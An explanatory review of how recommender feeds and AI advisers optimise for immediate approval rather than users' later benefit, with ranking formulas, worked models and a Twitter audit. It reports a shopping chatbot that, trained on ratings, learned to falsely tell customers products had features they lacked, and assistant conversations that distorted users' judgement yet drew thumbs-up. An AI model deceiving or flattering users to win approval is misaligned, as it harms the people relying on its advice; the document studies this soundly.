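# When What Users Approve of Now Is Not What Benefits Them Later: AI Recommendation and Advice

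## How systems learn from approval, and what counts as benefit

Recommender systems choose which posts, videos, products or places a person sees, and AI advisers answer questions about what that person should buy, study or do. Companies usually tune both on what users do or say within seconds or minutes. For example, a shopper who wants 8K resolution might ask a shop's chatbot which of three products has it. The chatbot names two. The shopper rates the conversation highly, buys one of them, and finds out at home that neither has 8K. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reports this false answer from an experiment in which a shopping chatbot was trained on ratings from simulated customers. The chatbot began to make the claim even though it had access to the correct specifications.

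The shopper's rating is an approval signal, which means anything a user does or says during or just after an interaction that the system counts as success. Clicks, views, time spent, likes, comments and shares are also approval signals, collectively called engagement. The useless purchase is the outcome, which means what the interaction later did for the user, measured separately from the approval signal. Companies can record approval immediately and in huge quantities, while outcomes come later and companies mostly can't observe them. So they use approval as a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters, and this causes problems when approval and outcomes differ.

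### How a feed ranks items

The social network X released the code behind its main feed in January, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), and published a large update in August. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a walk-through of the August version, gives the order of events. The system gathers a few thousand candidate posts. For each post, a model estimates how likely this particular viewer is to like it, reply, repost it, copy its link, mute the author, report it and so on, about sixty predictions in all. The system multiplies each prediction by a weight, adds up the results, makes some adjustments and sorts. Fifty posts survive and 35 reach the screen. Without the adjustments, the score of item *i* for user *u* is

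score(*u*, *i*) = Σ*ₐ* *wₐ* × P(*a* | *u*, *i*)

where *a* runs over the possible actions, P is the predicted probability of each action and *wₐ* is its weight. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, drew on a workshop with staff from seven large platforms and describe the same weighted sum as the usual core of a feed, often with hundreds of further terms on top.

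A machine-learned model estimates the probabilities, but people set the weights. *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies* (Hutchinson, 2026) lists the August weights: 0.5 for a like, 1 for a repost, 4 for a follow, 5 for a reply, about 20 for copying the post's link and −234 for a report. As JOPR explains, the report weight multiplies the probability that a particular viewer will report the post, not the number of reports it has already received, so the many users who concluded that one report cancels 468 likes misread the formula. Reports are so rare that their probability needs a large weight to affect the order of posts at all.

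The weights also change. By Mick's reading in *X AI Algorithm Update*, the weight on a like had risen to 0.708 by early December, and the weight on a tap on "not interested" had fallen from −43.2 to −55.72. Facebook's history shows how much the choice of weights can matter. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, Arvind Narayanan reconstructed the formula that Facebook introduced in 2018 to favour friends and family. It weighted a reshare 30 times as heavily as a like, and content that provoked outrage gained reach. In 2020 Facebook cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

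In a hypothetical example, a feed ranks two items, giving a click a weight of 1 and a like a weight of 5. Item A is a teaser that many people open but few like. Item B gets half as many clicks as A and twice as many likes.

| | Item A | Item B |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted click (weight 1) | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Predicted like (weight 5) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Score from engagement | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| Predicted "worth my time" answer (weight 0.5) | 0.3 | 0.7 |
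| Score with the survey term | 0.55 | 0.70 |

A ranks first on engagement alone, scoring 0.40 (0.30 + 5 × 0.02) to B's 0.35 (0.15 + 5 × 0.04). Suppose the platform adds a prediction of whether the user would say in a survey that the item was worth their time, with a weight of 0.5. This adds 0.15 to A and 0.35 to B, so B now ranks first by 0.70 to 0.55. With the same predictions about the user, any survey weight above 0.125 would put B first, because B leads by 0.4 on the survey question and trails by only 0.05 on engagement. Raising the weight of a like above 7.5 would also put B first, even without the survey.

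Real platforms use versions of the survey term. They ask a small random sample of users a question such as "Is this post worth your time?" and train a model to predict everyone else's answer. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop told Cunningham and colleagues that they already used such surveys. One reported a typical correlation of only about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the 0.3 and 0.7 in the table would in practice be rough guesses.

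### How an adviser is tuned on ratings

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) outlines how AI advisers are usually trained. Developers first train a large language model on a large amount of text. Then they collect human judgements, typically by showing people two responses and asking which is better. A second model, the preference model, learns to predict those choices. Finally, the developers adjust the adviser so that its responses score higher with the preference model. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers now also use other material, such as examples generated from written principles, but human feedback is still central. Like a feed, an adviser is trained to increase an estimate of approval, though it has no table of weights for clicks and replies.

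Liang and colleagues measured both approval and outcome during this kind of training. In each shopping conversation, the chatbot could see the price and eight features of three products, while the customer could learn the features only by asking. The outcome score was 0 if the customer bought nothing, −1 if they bought a product that lacked what they needed, and otherwise the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price they paid. As training on end-of-conversation ratings went on, satisfaction rose and the average outcome score fell below zero, which means the average customer would have done better to buy nothing. However, a language model played the customers and the raters, and the chatbots were small open models, so the result shows that the mechanism can work, but not how often it operates in commercial products.

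Evidence from real use points the same way but is less conclusive. Sharma and colleagues, two of the four at Anthropic, analysed 1.5 million conversations with its assistant, Claude. They looked for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to hand over a decision that ought to rest on the user's own values. Severe cases appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for these harms got a thumbs-up more often than the baseline. A few users sent personal messages that the assistant had drafted, then came back to say "it wasn't me". Transcripts rarely show what happened afterwards, so the ratings comparison concerns potential for harm rather than observed harm. The researchers also acknowledge that some people may have a robust wish to defer.

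### The feedback loop

Whatever users do with a system's output becomes data for the next round of training. Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, describes this loop as behaviour → data → algorithm → exposure → behaviour. Narayanan, writing for the Knight First Amendment Institute, estimates that one person who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years and skips half the videos generates more than half a million records.

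In the worked example, the engagement-only feed puts A on top. More people see A, about three in ten click, and the log records many successes for teasers. B is lower down, so fewer people see it and the log contains little data on how they would have responded to it. A model trained on that log will learn a lot about items like A. Cunningham and colleagues note a related difficulty for the platforms' own analysts, who can't easily work out from the items users were shown how quality and engagement relate among all the items that could have appeared.

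This kind of loop can arise without personalisation. Lerman cites the MusicLab experiment of 2006, in which visitors chose among songs by unknown artists and the site ranked the songs by earlier downloads. A few songs became much more popular than the rest, but which ones did so differed widely between identical copies of the site. A song's quality, as judged by listeners who saw no ranking, was a poor predictor of its success.

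Lerman calls the whole pattern functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between what a system is built to do, which is to predict observable behaviour, and the human goals those predictions are meant to serve. It is "functional" because it can occur even when the system works as designed and nobody intends harm. Lerman names three mechanisms. First, quick, emotional reactions are more frequent and easier to predict than considered judgements, so training favours them. Second, the feedback loop amplifies small early differences. Third, the effects add up across millions of users to social ones such as polarisation. On this account, more data and better prediction will not help, because a system could predict every click and still serve its users badly.

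The paper offers a framework but no new measurements, and it assumes that these systems predict people very well. Narayanan's figures for the Knight First Amendment Institute point to weaker prediction. In 2023, users on most platforms engaged with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and users on TikTok with a little over 5%. Lerman's central point still holds, because a system that predicts the wrong quantity, even poorly, still shifts recommendations in the wrong direction. But the low engagement rates do suggest that some bad recommendations are simply mistakes that better prediction would fix.

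### Four meanings of long-term benefit

Long-term benefit is the obvious replacement if approval is the wrong target, but people in this field use the phrase to mean at least four different things.

Companies mostly define benefit as continued use, which they measure by retention, or whether users are still on the service weeks or months later. Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, a paper from Google, observe that when recommender researchers moved from clicks to "long-term value", they mostly defined value as retention or sustained engagement. *Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) is a recent example. It describes feeding users' own perceptions of content into the last ranking stage of a social media platform, and reports gains in engagement, retention and content quality over a 14-day test. Returning to a service takes more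 of a decision than tapping a headline, but suppose someone opens a video app every night, loses an hour of sleep to it, wants to stop, and after some months has started opening it in the mornings as well. This user counts as retained and is using the app more, but is worse off. Denton and colleagues say that such metrics often miss harms like addiction and can make them worse.

Later satisfaction means what users say once the moment has passed. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long-Term User Value* (2025) describes roughly the same idea as people's "deliberative, forward-looking aspirations or preferences", and treats widespread regret or a reported loss of self-control as evidence that a design is failing its users. The video app fails by that standard. But satisfaction can also last because the user never learns the facts. Under the scoring rule of Liang and colleagues, a customer who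 pays $1,000 for a suitable product when another suitable one costs $500 gets 0.5 out of 1. Using the product won't reveal the cheaper one, so the customer may be pleased with it for years.

Objective results include price paid, exam marks, task time and portfolio returns, which outsiders can check without asking users how they felt. These results can improve while something else gets worse. Denton and colleagues cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which early productivity gains from AI came with a gradual erosion of expertise.

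Those specialists stood to lose retained ability, meaning what a person can still do without the tool. Researchers measure it with a withdrawal test, taking the AI help away and seeing how people perform. Losing a skill does not always harm the person. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who can no longer navigate by the stars but has GPS, which they don't consider disempowerment. The skill matters when people may have to work without the tool or catch its errors, as was presumably true of the specialists. Retained ability can also conflict directly with continued use. If a learner becomes fluent with a language app and then deletes it, the company records a lost user even though the learner got everything the app promised.

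### Three ways the gap opens

Sometimes a user gives in to temptation and opens an item that, on reflection, they could say is not worth the time. *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) lists temptation and habit among the reasons why revealed preference, the wants that an observer infers from a person's choices, is an imperfect guide to welfare. In a 2018 passage that Cunningham and colleagues quote, Facebook's founder Mark Zuckerberg said that people engage more with content close to the limit of what the rules allow "even when they tell us afterwards they don't like the content". Economists and computer scientists have built formal models of this case. Here stated preference, what users say they want when asked, holds information that the click lacks, and a "worth my time" term can use it.

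A survey at the end of the chat would not have helped the shopper, who had thought about the purchase but was missing a fact. It would have collected the same mistaken approval as the rating did. Uğurel and Yabe describe a milder case, in which a person drives across town through heavy traffic to a highly rated restaurant and leaves wishing they had gone to a café nearby. They define the net benefit of an outing as the enjoyment minus the time and money spent getting there. The restaurant's rating averages other people's enjoyment and does not account for this person's drive. When users cannot judge quality at the time, the system needs later information, either from hindsight feedback, which is a rating made after the user has seen what followed, or from a measure that does not depend on the user's opinion.

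Using a system can also change the user, which makes even a late, well-informed rating hard to interpret. A student who has relied on an assistant for a year may rate it more highly than ever because writing without it has become difficult. Denton and colleagues warn of a false sense of competence in such cases. Tastes can also shift, which Lerman calls preference drift. Lerman asks for studies that follow the same people over time, since a single snapshot cannot show whether a feed adapted to its users' tastes or changed them. Testing users without the tool, or comparing them with measurements from before they had it, can settle whether their abilities have changed. There may be no neutral way to judge a change in taste, because the same person would judge it differently before and after, and researchers disagree about whose judgement should define benefit.

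Real cases mix these routes. The people who regretted sending an assistant's messages may have taken the easy option against their better judgement, or they may not have known how the words would sound to someone who knew them. One phrase that Sharma and colleagues report, "I should have listened to my own intuition", fits the first explanation better but does not settle the question.

### What each kind of study can show

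Mathematical models can prove that a gap between present approval and later benefit follows from stated assumptions about users, and show how large it grows, but they cannot show how many real users fit those assumptions. To find out, researchers use audits and surveys that compare what a feed shows people with what they say they want, so the results depend on stated preference. Platforms run the largest randomised experiments. Tests before a product launch usually last one or two weeks, according to Cunningham and colleagues. To measure slower effects, platforms keep a random holdout group of users on an older or different version, typically for six to twelve months. Most of these experiments track use. Outside researchers who change people's feeds or pay them to stay away can measure mood or knowledge instead, but usually with fewer people and for less time. Experiments on advice compare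 users' ratings with the quality of the answer, which the researchers already know, so they are the best test of whether people can judge advice when they get it. Trials with students and professionals can measure loss of skill if the researchers also test people after taking the AI away.

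## Mathematical models of the gap

Researchers who model a feed start from assumptions about how people choose and work out what happens when a platform tunes the feed using those choices. These models show when engagement and benefit can diverge, but they don't measure how often that happens. Researchers also disagree about the cause. Some attribute the gap to an impulse to keep scrolling or an item too tempting to pass over. Others attribute it to minority tastes that barely show up in clicks, or to what a user gives up by trying to correct the feed.

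### An impulsive self and a deliberate self

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a feed to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest empties the bowl, and the host, who wants the guest to be happy, takes this as a sign of enjoyment and refills it. The guest had hoped someone would move it out of reach. The platform in their model also has good intentions, but makes the same mistake because it can observe only how long people stay.

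Each user in the model has two selves, an impulsive one (system 1) and a deliberate one (system 2). If the current item appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one without considering whether to leave. If it doesn't, the deliberate self takes over and can end the session. The deliberate self also decides whether to open the app, by estimating what an average visit is worth, including the part it won't control. Kleinberg and colleagues treat the deliberate self's preferences as the user's real ones.

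A simplified version with made-up numbers gives the main result. After each item, the user continues with probability *q*, for whatever reason. An item is worth *v* on average and uses time that would have been worth 0.2 elsewhere. The average session then lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items and has a net value of (*v* − 0.2)/(1 − *q*).

| Feed | Value per item (*v*) | Chance of continuing (*q*) | Average length | Net value of a visit |
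|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.6 | 0.5 | 2 items | +0.8 |
| X | 0.25 | 0.9 | 10 items | +0.5 |
| Z | 0.19 | 0.95 | 20 items | −0.2 |

A platform that measures only session length will prefer X to Y and Z to X. Switching from Y to X makes sessions five times as long but reduces the user's benefit by more than a third. Switching from X to Z doubles their length, but the average visit then leaves the user worse off than staying away, so the deliberate self stops coming and engagement falls to zero. The platform's records would show a long rise in engagement and then the sudden loss of one of its most active users. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this pattern with people who publicly announce that they are deleting their accounts, who are often very heavy users.

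The simplified version lumps together all the reasons for continuing, while the full model separates them. Here *v* is what an item is worth while the user is still interested. The span, *s*, is the probability after each item that the deliberate self wants more. (The paper writes this as *q*.) The moreishness, *p*, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self. A session has two phases. Interest lasts for 1/(1 − *s*) items on average, and each of them brings a net gain of *v* − 0.2. Then the deliberate self wants to leave but has to wait for an item that fails to hook the impulsive self. This takes another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which are worth nothing and cost 0.2 each. So

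average length = 1/(1 − *s*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

net value = (*v* − 0.2)/(1 − *s*) − 0.2 × *p*/(1 − *p*)

Under these formulas, Feed X could be either of two feeds. In the first, all ten items are worth 0.25 and the user watches none of them on impulse. In the second, the user gets two excellent items worth 1.25 each, then watches eight more on impulse that are worth nothing. Both average 0.25 per item and give +0.5 per visit. Leaving early would reduce the user's gain in the first feed, but leaving after the two excellent items in the second would raise it to +2.1. Session length is the same in both, so the platform can't use it to decide whether to help people leave.

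### Why the direction of change matters

A platform does not choose value, span and moreishness directly. It changes things it can see, such as the topic or length of videos, and the three hidden properties shift along with them. Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations that the available content can produce the content manifold. Whether more engagement helps the user depends on the direction in which the platform moves across it. Starting from feed Y with no moreishness, the formulas give:

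| Change | *v* | *s* | *p* | Average length | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0 | 2 items | +0.8 |
| More items that the user wants to see | 0.6 | 0.75 | 0 | 4 items | +1.6 |
| More hooks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.67 | 4 items | +0.4 |
| Still more hooks | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 items | 0 |
| More hooks and better items | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3 items | +1.0 |

Adding items that people want and adding hooks both double the length of a session, but the wanted items double its net value while the hooks halve it. If the platform adds more hooks, the net value falls to zero at *p* = 0.8, and any further increase makes the user quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in general, when only moreishness changes, engagement is highest at the setting that leaves the user with zero net value. Every extra hook lengthens the session as long as the user keeps coming, so a platform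 that wants longer sessions will keep adding hooks until the user is about to quit.

The last row shows that moreishness is not always harmful. A livelier presenter, for example, might make a science video both harder to stop watching and more worthwhile. If each item's value rises by 0.4 times the moreishness, net value rises with engagement until it peaks at +1.0 at three items per session, so engagement is a good guide up to that point. Beyond it, engagement keeps rising to about nine and a half items, while net value falls to zero.

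Engagement can also be misleading when users aren't acting on impulse. For example, a platform may choose a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. The series has a higher span and a lower value per item. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, in their model, if the feed with the most engagement is worse for the user than the best available feed, it must either be more moreish or have a higher span and a lower value.

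They also prove that, conversely, engagement works well as a target when no content is very moreish and all of it has about the same value. For example, suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.05 and every item's value is within 0.02 of 0.6. By their bound, a user whose ideal session has two items loses at most about 0.11, out of a net value of roughly 0.8, when the platform maximises engagement.

A platform could try to find out which direction it has taken by surveying people after sessions of different lengths. If interest and impulse are equally persistent (*s* = *p*), about half of a long session falls in the interested phase. One more item then adds *v*/2 on average and subtracts 0.2, so longer sessions go with happier users only when *v* is above 0.4. If impulse is more persistent than interest, satisfaction must eventually fall as sessions get longer. A platform can also ask people how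 long they meant to stay and compare this with how long they stayed. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising the difference, because someone who never visits spends no unwanted time there. If sessions get longer while fewer people come, the feed is probably becoming more moreish.

### Breaks, habits and the limits of the two selves

The model depends on the assumption that an appealing item can keep people scrolling without their deciding to continue. People's choices do sometimes conflict with their plans outside feeds. For instance, researchers found that customers of an online DVD service watched films in a different order from the one in which they had queued them. But this finding does not establish how much of anyone's scrolling is impulsive.

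Suggested breaks offer a more direct test. In the model, a break is an item with little value and little moreishness that gives the deliberate self a chance to leave. Breaks should therefore shorten sessions sharply in a moreish feed and make little difference elsewhere. If people who say they overstay kept scrolling past every break, that would be strong evidence against the model.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a short-video platform that sent "sleep reminders" between 1 and 5 a.m. to a randomly chosen group of users. The reminders were clips of celebrities urging people to rest. Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the treated group and overall use by 2.18%, and engagement stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Because the clips were entertaining content, they were hardly breaks in the model's sense, and the result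 is weaker evidence against the model than it first appears. The feed had been showing some users less celebrity content than they would watch, and their responses to the clips led the algorithm to recommend more of it.

The experiment exposes a simplification that Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge. In their model, content stays the same however the user behaves, while a real feed adapts. Luo and colleagues describe the change as a better match between content and preferences. On the two-selves account, people might equally watch more at three in the morning because the feed had become more moreish, and usage data can't show which explanation is right.

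The model also leaves out the effects of past use. In economic theories of addiction, earlier consumption changes how much a person will enjoy the next dose and how bad it feels to go without. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) applies this idea to large-scale data from short-video users and reports severe addiction patterns. If past use makes stopping painful, some people will keep visiting a feed they would be better off never having opened, and the abrupt exit may never happen. Evidence that regretful heavy users mostly stay for years would favour the addiction account. The paper also includes a simulator of user behaviour, meant for reducing addiction, and notes that companies could use it to keep adults on a service just short of burnout. In the two-selves model, the engagement-maximising feed leaves people close to that point.

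### Enrichment and temptation

Kleinberg and colleagues mainly study how long people stay, while Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2025), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, study which item people pick. One of the three once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, a film of nearly four hours, from Netflix's DVD service and returned it unwatched four months later. The same person finally watched it on a 15-hour flight, where there was little else to do.

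In their model, every item has an enrichment, *e*, which is what the user really gains from it, and a temptation, *t*, which is its pull at the moment of choice. Both can differ from person to person. The user also has an outside option, such as another app, sleep or work. The user picks whatever has the highest choice score:

choice score = λ*e* + (1 − λ)*t*

The weight λ is between 0 and 1, and a low λ means temptation dominates. Suppose λ is 0.25 and a platform offers only a lecture with enrichment 8 and temptation 2. The lecture scores 3.5. The outside option has enrichment 2 and temptation 3 and scores 2.75, so the user watches the lecture and gains 8. If the platform then adds a gossip clip with enrichment 1 and temptation 6, the clip scores 4.75, the user picks it, and the gain drops from 8 to 1.

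In a standard model, an extra item cannot make users worse off, because they would ignore it if it were worse for them. Once the model includes temptation, the loss has no limit in theory, since an item can be extremely harmful and still tempting enough to be chosen. Kleinberg and colleagues find a related effect when users choose from a menu. Each extra thumbnail improves the selection but also raises the chance that something tempts the impulsive self. The effect on session length is hard to predict, because a deliberate self that fears getting drawn in may become pickier and leave sooner.

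It does not follow that platforms should recommend whatever is most enriching, since people may not choose it. Anwar and colleagues propose an algorithm that scores each item by the enrichment the user can expect if the platform recommends it:

expected enrichment = P(user picks the item) × *e*(item) + P(user does not) × *e*(outside option)

For example, suppose there are three videos and two users. One user would otherwise gamble online (enrichment 0), and the other would revise for an exam (enrichment 10). For simplicity, both are equally likely to pick each video.

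| Video | Enrichment | Chance of being picked | Expected enrichment for the gambler | Expected enrichment for the student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical lecture | 9 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 9.90 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 0.80 | 4.00 | 6.00 |
| Cat video | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 1.45 |

The algorithm would recommend the science show to the gambler, because it is tempting enough to compete with the casino and still worth watching. Even the cat video does slightly better than the lecture, because it keeps the gambler away from the casino. For the student, recommending nothing would be best, at 10. Of the three videos, the lecture comes closest, because most students would ignore it and go back to their books. Anwar and colleagues prove that choosing the best item in each round also gives the highest total over many rounds. The proof assumes that the platform knows everything except the user's current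 outside option.

Real platforms know much less, so Anwar and colleagues estimate the hidden quantities from choices and ratings. They assume that people give enrichment more weight when they rate an item than when they choose one. An item that people often pick but rate poorly is then probably tempting rather than enriching. The platform also needs to estimate how enriching people's alternatives are, and Anwar and colleagues suggest brief surveys for this.

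The team simulated 1,000 users choosing among 250 items, with 25 warm-up rounds followed by 50 rounds of recommendations. Their algorithm produced more enrichment than recommending by clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation, even when it had to estimate the hidden quantities. When the alternatives off the platform were tempting but low in enrichment, recommending by clicks or pure temptation did better than recommending by ratings or pure enrichment, for the same reason that recommending the cat video did better than recommending the lecture.

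The algorithm also did best in a test based on MovieLens, a large public collection of film ratings. The ratings were real, but Anwar and colleagues had to simulate what users were shown and how they chose. They also assumed that the ratings reflected enrichment alone. So in both tests, the users behaved according to the model. The results show that the method works if the model is right, but they are weak evidence about real viewers.

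The assumption about ratings is the most open to challenge. If people rated clips as impulsively as they clicked on them, and felt regret only days later, then ratings and choices would reflect the same mixture of enrichment and temptation, and the algorithm could not separate the two. The assumption would also fail in cases like the 8K shopper's, which require hindsight feedback. Another obstacle is commercial, because the algorithm's best recommendation for some users is to go and do something else. Anwar and colleagues also note that the model suits services such as YouTube and Netflix, where people choose what to watch, better than social feeds, where seeing a post and consuming it are nearly the same thing.

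### Popular and niche items

Engagement can mislead even when users are never tempted. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) assumes that each person picks the best item on offer, or nothing if the outside option is better. Most people prefer popular content and a minority prefers niche content. The platform shows several items at a time, over many rounds. It does not know at first which group each person belongs to, but it can learn from their choices.

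The gap arises because engagement measures only whether a user picked an item. An item the user loves counts the same as one that is barely better than nothing. When a user with niche tastes settles for a popular item, the recommendation is counted as a success.

In an invented example of this effect, 95 of 100 users prefer popular items and 5 prefer niche ones. Any chosen item is worth 1, except that a niche item is worth 10 to a niche fan. When the platform shows two popular items, 90% of the fans of popular items and 50% of the niche fans pick something. When it shows one of each, 85% of the fans of popular items and 90% of the niche fans do. Once the platform has learned which kind each user prefers, it can show everyone a suitable pair, and 90% of both groups pick something.

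| Recommendations | Picks per round | Total value per round |
|---|---|---|
| Popular items for everyone | 88 | 88 |
| One popular and one niche item for everyone | 85.25 | 125.75 |
| A suitable pair for each user, after learning | 90 | 130.5 |

Tailored recommendations raise engagement by about 2% and value by almost half. But the platform must first learn from showing mixed pairs, which loses 2.75 picks per round. If learning takes ten rounds, the platform needs another 14 rounds to make up for the lost picks. With only one niche fan among the 100 users, it would need about 114, because picks are lost across the whole audience and only one person's extra picks make up for them.

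Besbes and colleagues represent the platform's patience with a discount factor between 0 and 1, which makes each round count for less than the one before. They prove that for any discount factor below 1, showing only popular items maximizes engagement if the niche audience is small enough. They then propose a policy that starts with a varied selection and adapts as it learns. If the discount factor is close enough to 1, this policy comes close to the best achievable result on both engagement and value. Both results can hold when niche fans are few and the platform is very patient, because the varied policy loses some engagement, but little compared with the total over a long future.

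Patience may be the harder condition to meet in practice. Suppose each round in the example takes a day. A typical two-week test before a launch would record ten days of losses and four days of gains, and the team would probably cancel the change.

Besbes and colleagues and Anwar and colleagues reach opposite conclusions about adding an item to the selection. Besbes and colleagues consider it a low-risk way to learn, because anyone who dislikes the niche item can take the popular one beside it, while Anwar and colleagues find that the added item may lead users to choose something worse. They disagree because they make different assumptions about whether users pick what is best for them. A platform could test this by adding unfamiliar items at random and later asking people about what they chose. If satisfaction fell because people kept choosing the new items and regretting it, that would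 count against Besbes and colleagues' model of popular and niche items. So would a large drop in engagement among the majority. Such a drop may well occur in a feed that plays one video at a time, because there the niche item replaces a popular one instead of appearing beside it.

### What it costs a user to steer

In these models the user either accepts what the platform offers or leaves, but people can also try to train their feeds. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) examines when that works for someone whose attention does not match their interests. In its model, the user's deliberate self decides whether to start an item, and their impulsive self decides how long to stay with it.

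In Shirali's model, content is either tempting or rewarding. Everyone spends longer on tempting content, but some users get more out of rewarding content. Shirali's example is someone who wants calm music while working but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. The algorithm is designed to maximise listening time. It starts with an estimate of the user's type and updates it after each response. If the user always accepts the singer's songs, playing anything else would not increase listening time.

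To change this, the user must refuse tempting items often enough that recommending them yields less engagement than recommending rewarding ones. If a tempting item holds the user for ten minutes and a rewarding one for five, the user has to accept fewer than half of the tempting items. The user also loses something with each refusal, because the singer's songs still have some value.

The trade-off is easiest to follow when a single refusal is enough to reveal the user's taste. Let the tempting item be worth *r*ₐ and the rewarding one *r*ᵦ, and let the user discount each later step by a factor γ. Accepting tempting items forever is worth *r*ₐ/(1 − γ). Refusing once and getting rewarding items from then on is worth γ*r*ᵦ/(1 − γ). So refusing pays only if γ is greater than *r*ₐ/*r*ᵦ. Shirali expresses this as the number of steps that the user must effectively look ahead:

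1/(1 − γ) > *r*ᵦ/(*r*ᵦ − *r*ₐ)

If the rewarding item is worth 1 and the tempting one 0.5, the user needs a horizon of more than two steps to steer the algorithm. If the tempting one is worth 0.9, the horizon must exceed ten. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative. A user with a long enough horizon loses only a fixed amount while the algorithm adjusts. With a shorter horizon, the user gives in and keeps getting tempting content, and the loss grows as the session goes on.

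The outcome also depends on other users. The condition on the horizon applies when most of the audience leads the algorithm to recommend tempting content. If enough people share the user's taste and are prepared to refuse tempting content, the algorithm recommends rewarding content from the beginning. They then lose nothing by being prepared to refuse, because the tempting items never appear. Users with unusual tastes don't get this benefit.

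A "not interested" button can reduce the user's burden. Suppose pressing it takes 0.05 in effort. The user can then signal a preference without refusing every tempting item, and so keeps some of the value of those items. If the tempting item is worth 0.9 and the attention times are ten and five minutes, the necessary horizon falls from ten steps to six. Pressing the button must take some effort, but not much. X's "not interested" option is roughly this kind of signal.

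Shirali assumes that users know what each kind of content is worth to them, that the algorithm fully understands their strategies, and that the deliberate self can always refuse. The conclusions depend mostly on the last assumption. It would be doubtful if people who wanted a different feed could not resist the tempting items, or if they skipped them for weeks and the recommendations barely changed.

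There is good evidence that people try to steer their recommendations. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) had 750 participants listen to songs on a custom music player. They told some participants that the algorithm mainly used likes and dislikes, and others that it mainly used listening time. Those told about likes and dislikes used the like and dislike buttons 1.9 times as much as those told about listening time. Participants who expected personal recommendations at the end also behaved differently from those who did not. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some said they ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it.

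This is the sacrifice that Shirali's model requires, and a platform may also misread a deliberate refusal as dislike. But Cen and colleagues controlled which songs people heard, so the experiment could not show whether steering improves a real feed. People also have time to decide about each song in a music player, while a video feed that starts the next clip automatically gives them far fewer chances to refuse deliberately.

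## Audits and surveys that ask users what they want

The models assume that what users choose can differ from what they would want on reflection. To find out whether this happens on a real platform, researchers have to ask users, as one team did on Twitter (now X) in February 2023.

### The Twitter audit

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, studied 806 American adults who used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least 50 accounts. Each participant installed a browser extension that hid the page while it collected the first ten tweets the ranking algorithm had picked for them. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts the participant followed. They mixed the two sets in random order and asked how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author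 seemed, and how the tweet made the participant feel. If a tweet was political, they also asked how the participant now felt about their own side and the other. Finally, they asked of every tweet whether the participant wanted to be shown tweets like it.

The team registered its hypotheses and analysis plan in advance, which made it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards. It used the chronological feed as the baseline because that feed reflects users' deliberate choices of whom to follow. Someone who follows angry accounts will see angry tweets in both feeds, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds.

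The table gives the difference between the algorithmic and chronological feeds in standard deviations, a unit based on how much the ratings varied in the chronological feed. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

| Rating | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

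The algorithm also picked tweets with more hostility between the political sides (+0.24), and participants felt worse about the other side after reading its selection (−0.17).

Participants wanted the algorithm's tweets only slightly more than the newest ones, and they wanted its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's internal experiments had shown that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithmic feed. A company that looked only at time spent would have considered the algorithm a clear success.

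Milli and colleagues had predicted that readers would feel happier and less angry, sad or anxious with the algorithm's tweets, because platforms favour algorithms that bring people back. Readers did feel happier (+0.12), but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. The audit does not prove that anger made the political tweets unwelcome, because the algorithmic feed included accounts that participants did not follow, and people may just care less about strangers' political opinions. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and rating about twenty tweets in a row may have tired them.

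### A feed built from the answers

Milli and colleagues then used the answers to simulate a third feed. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if indifferent and −1 if not, and kept the ten highest-scoring of the roughly twenty. Compared with the algorithm's selection, this feed contained less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and fewer partisan tweets. But it became less partisan almost entirely by dropping tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side but about as much towards the other side. Participants' feelings about the two sides were not detectably better than with the algorithm's tweets.

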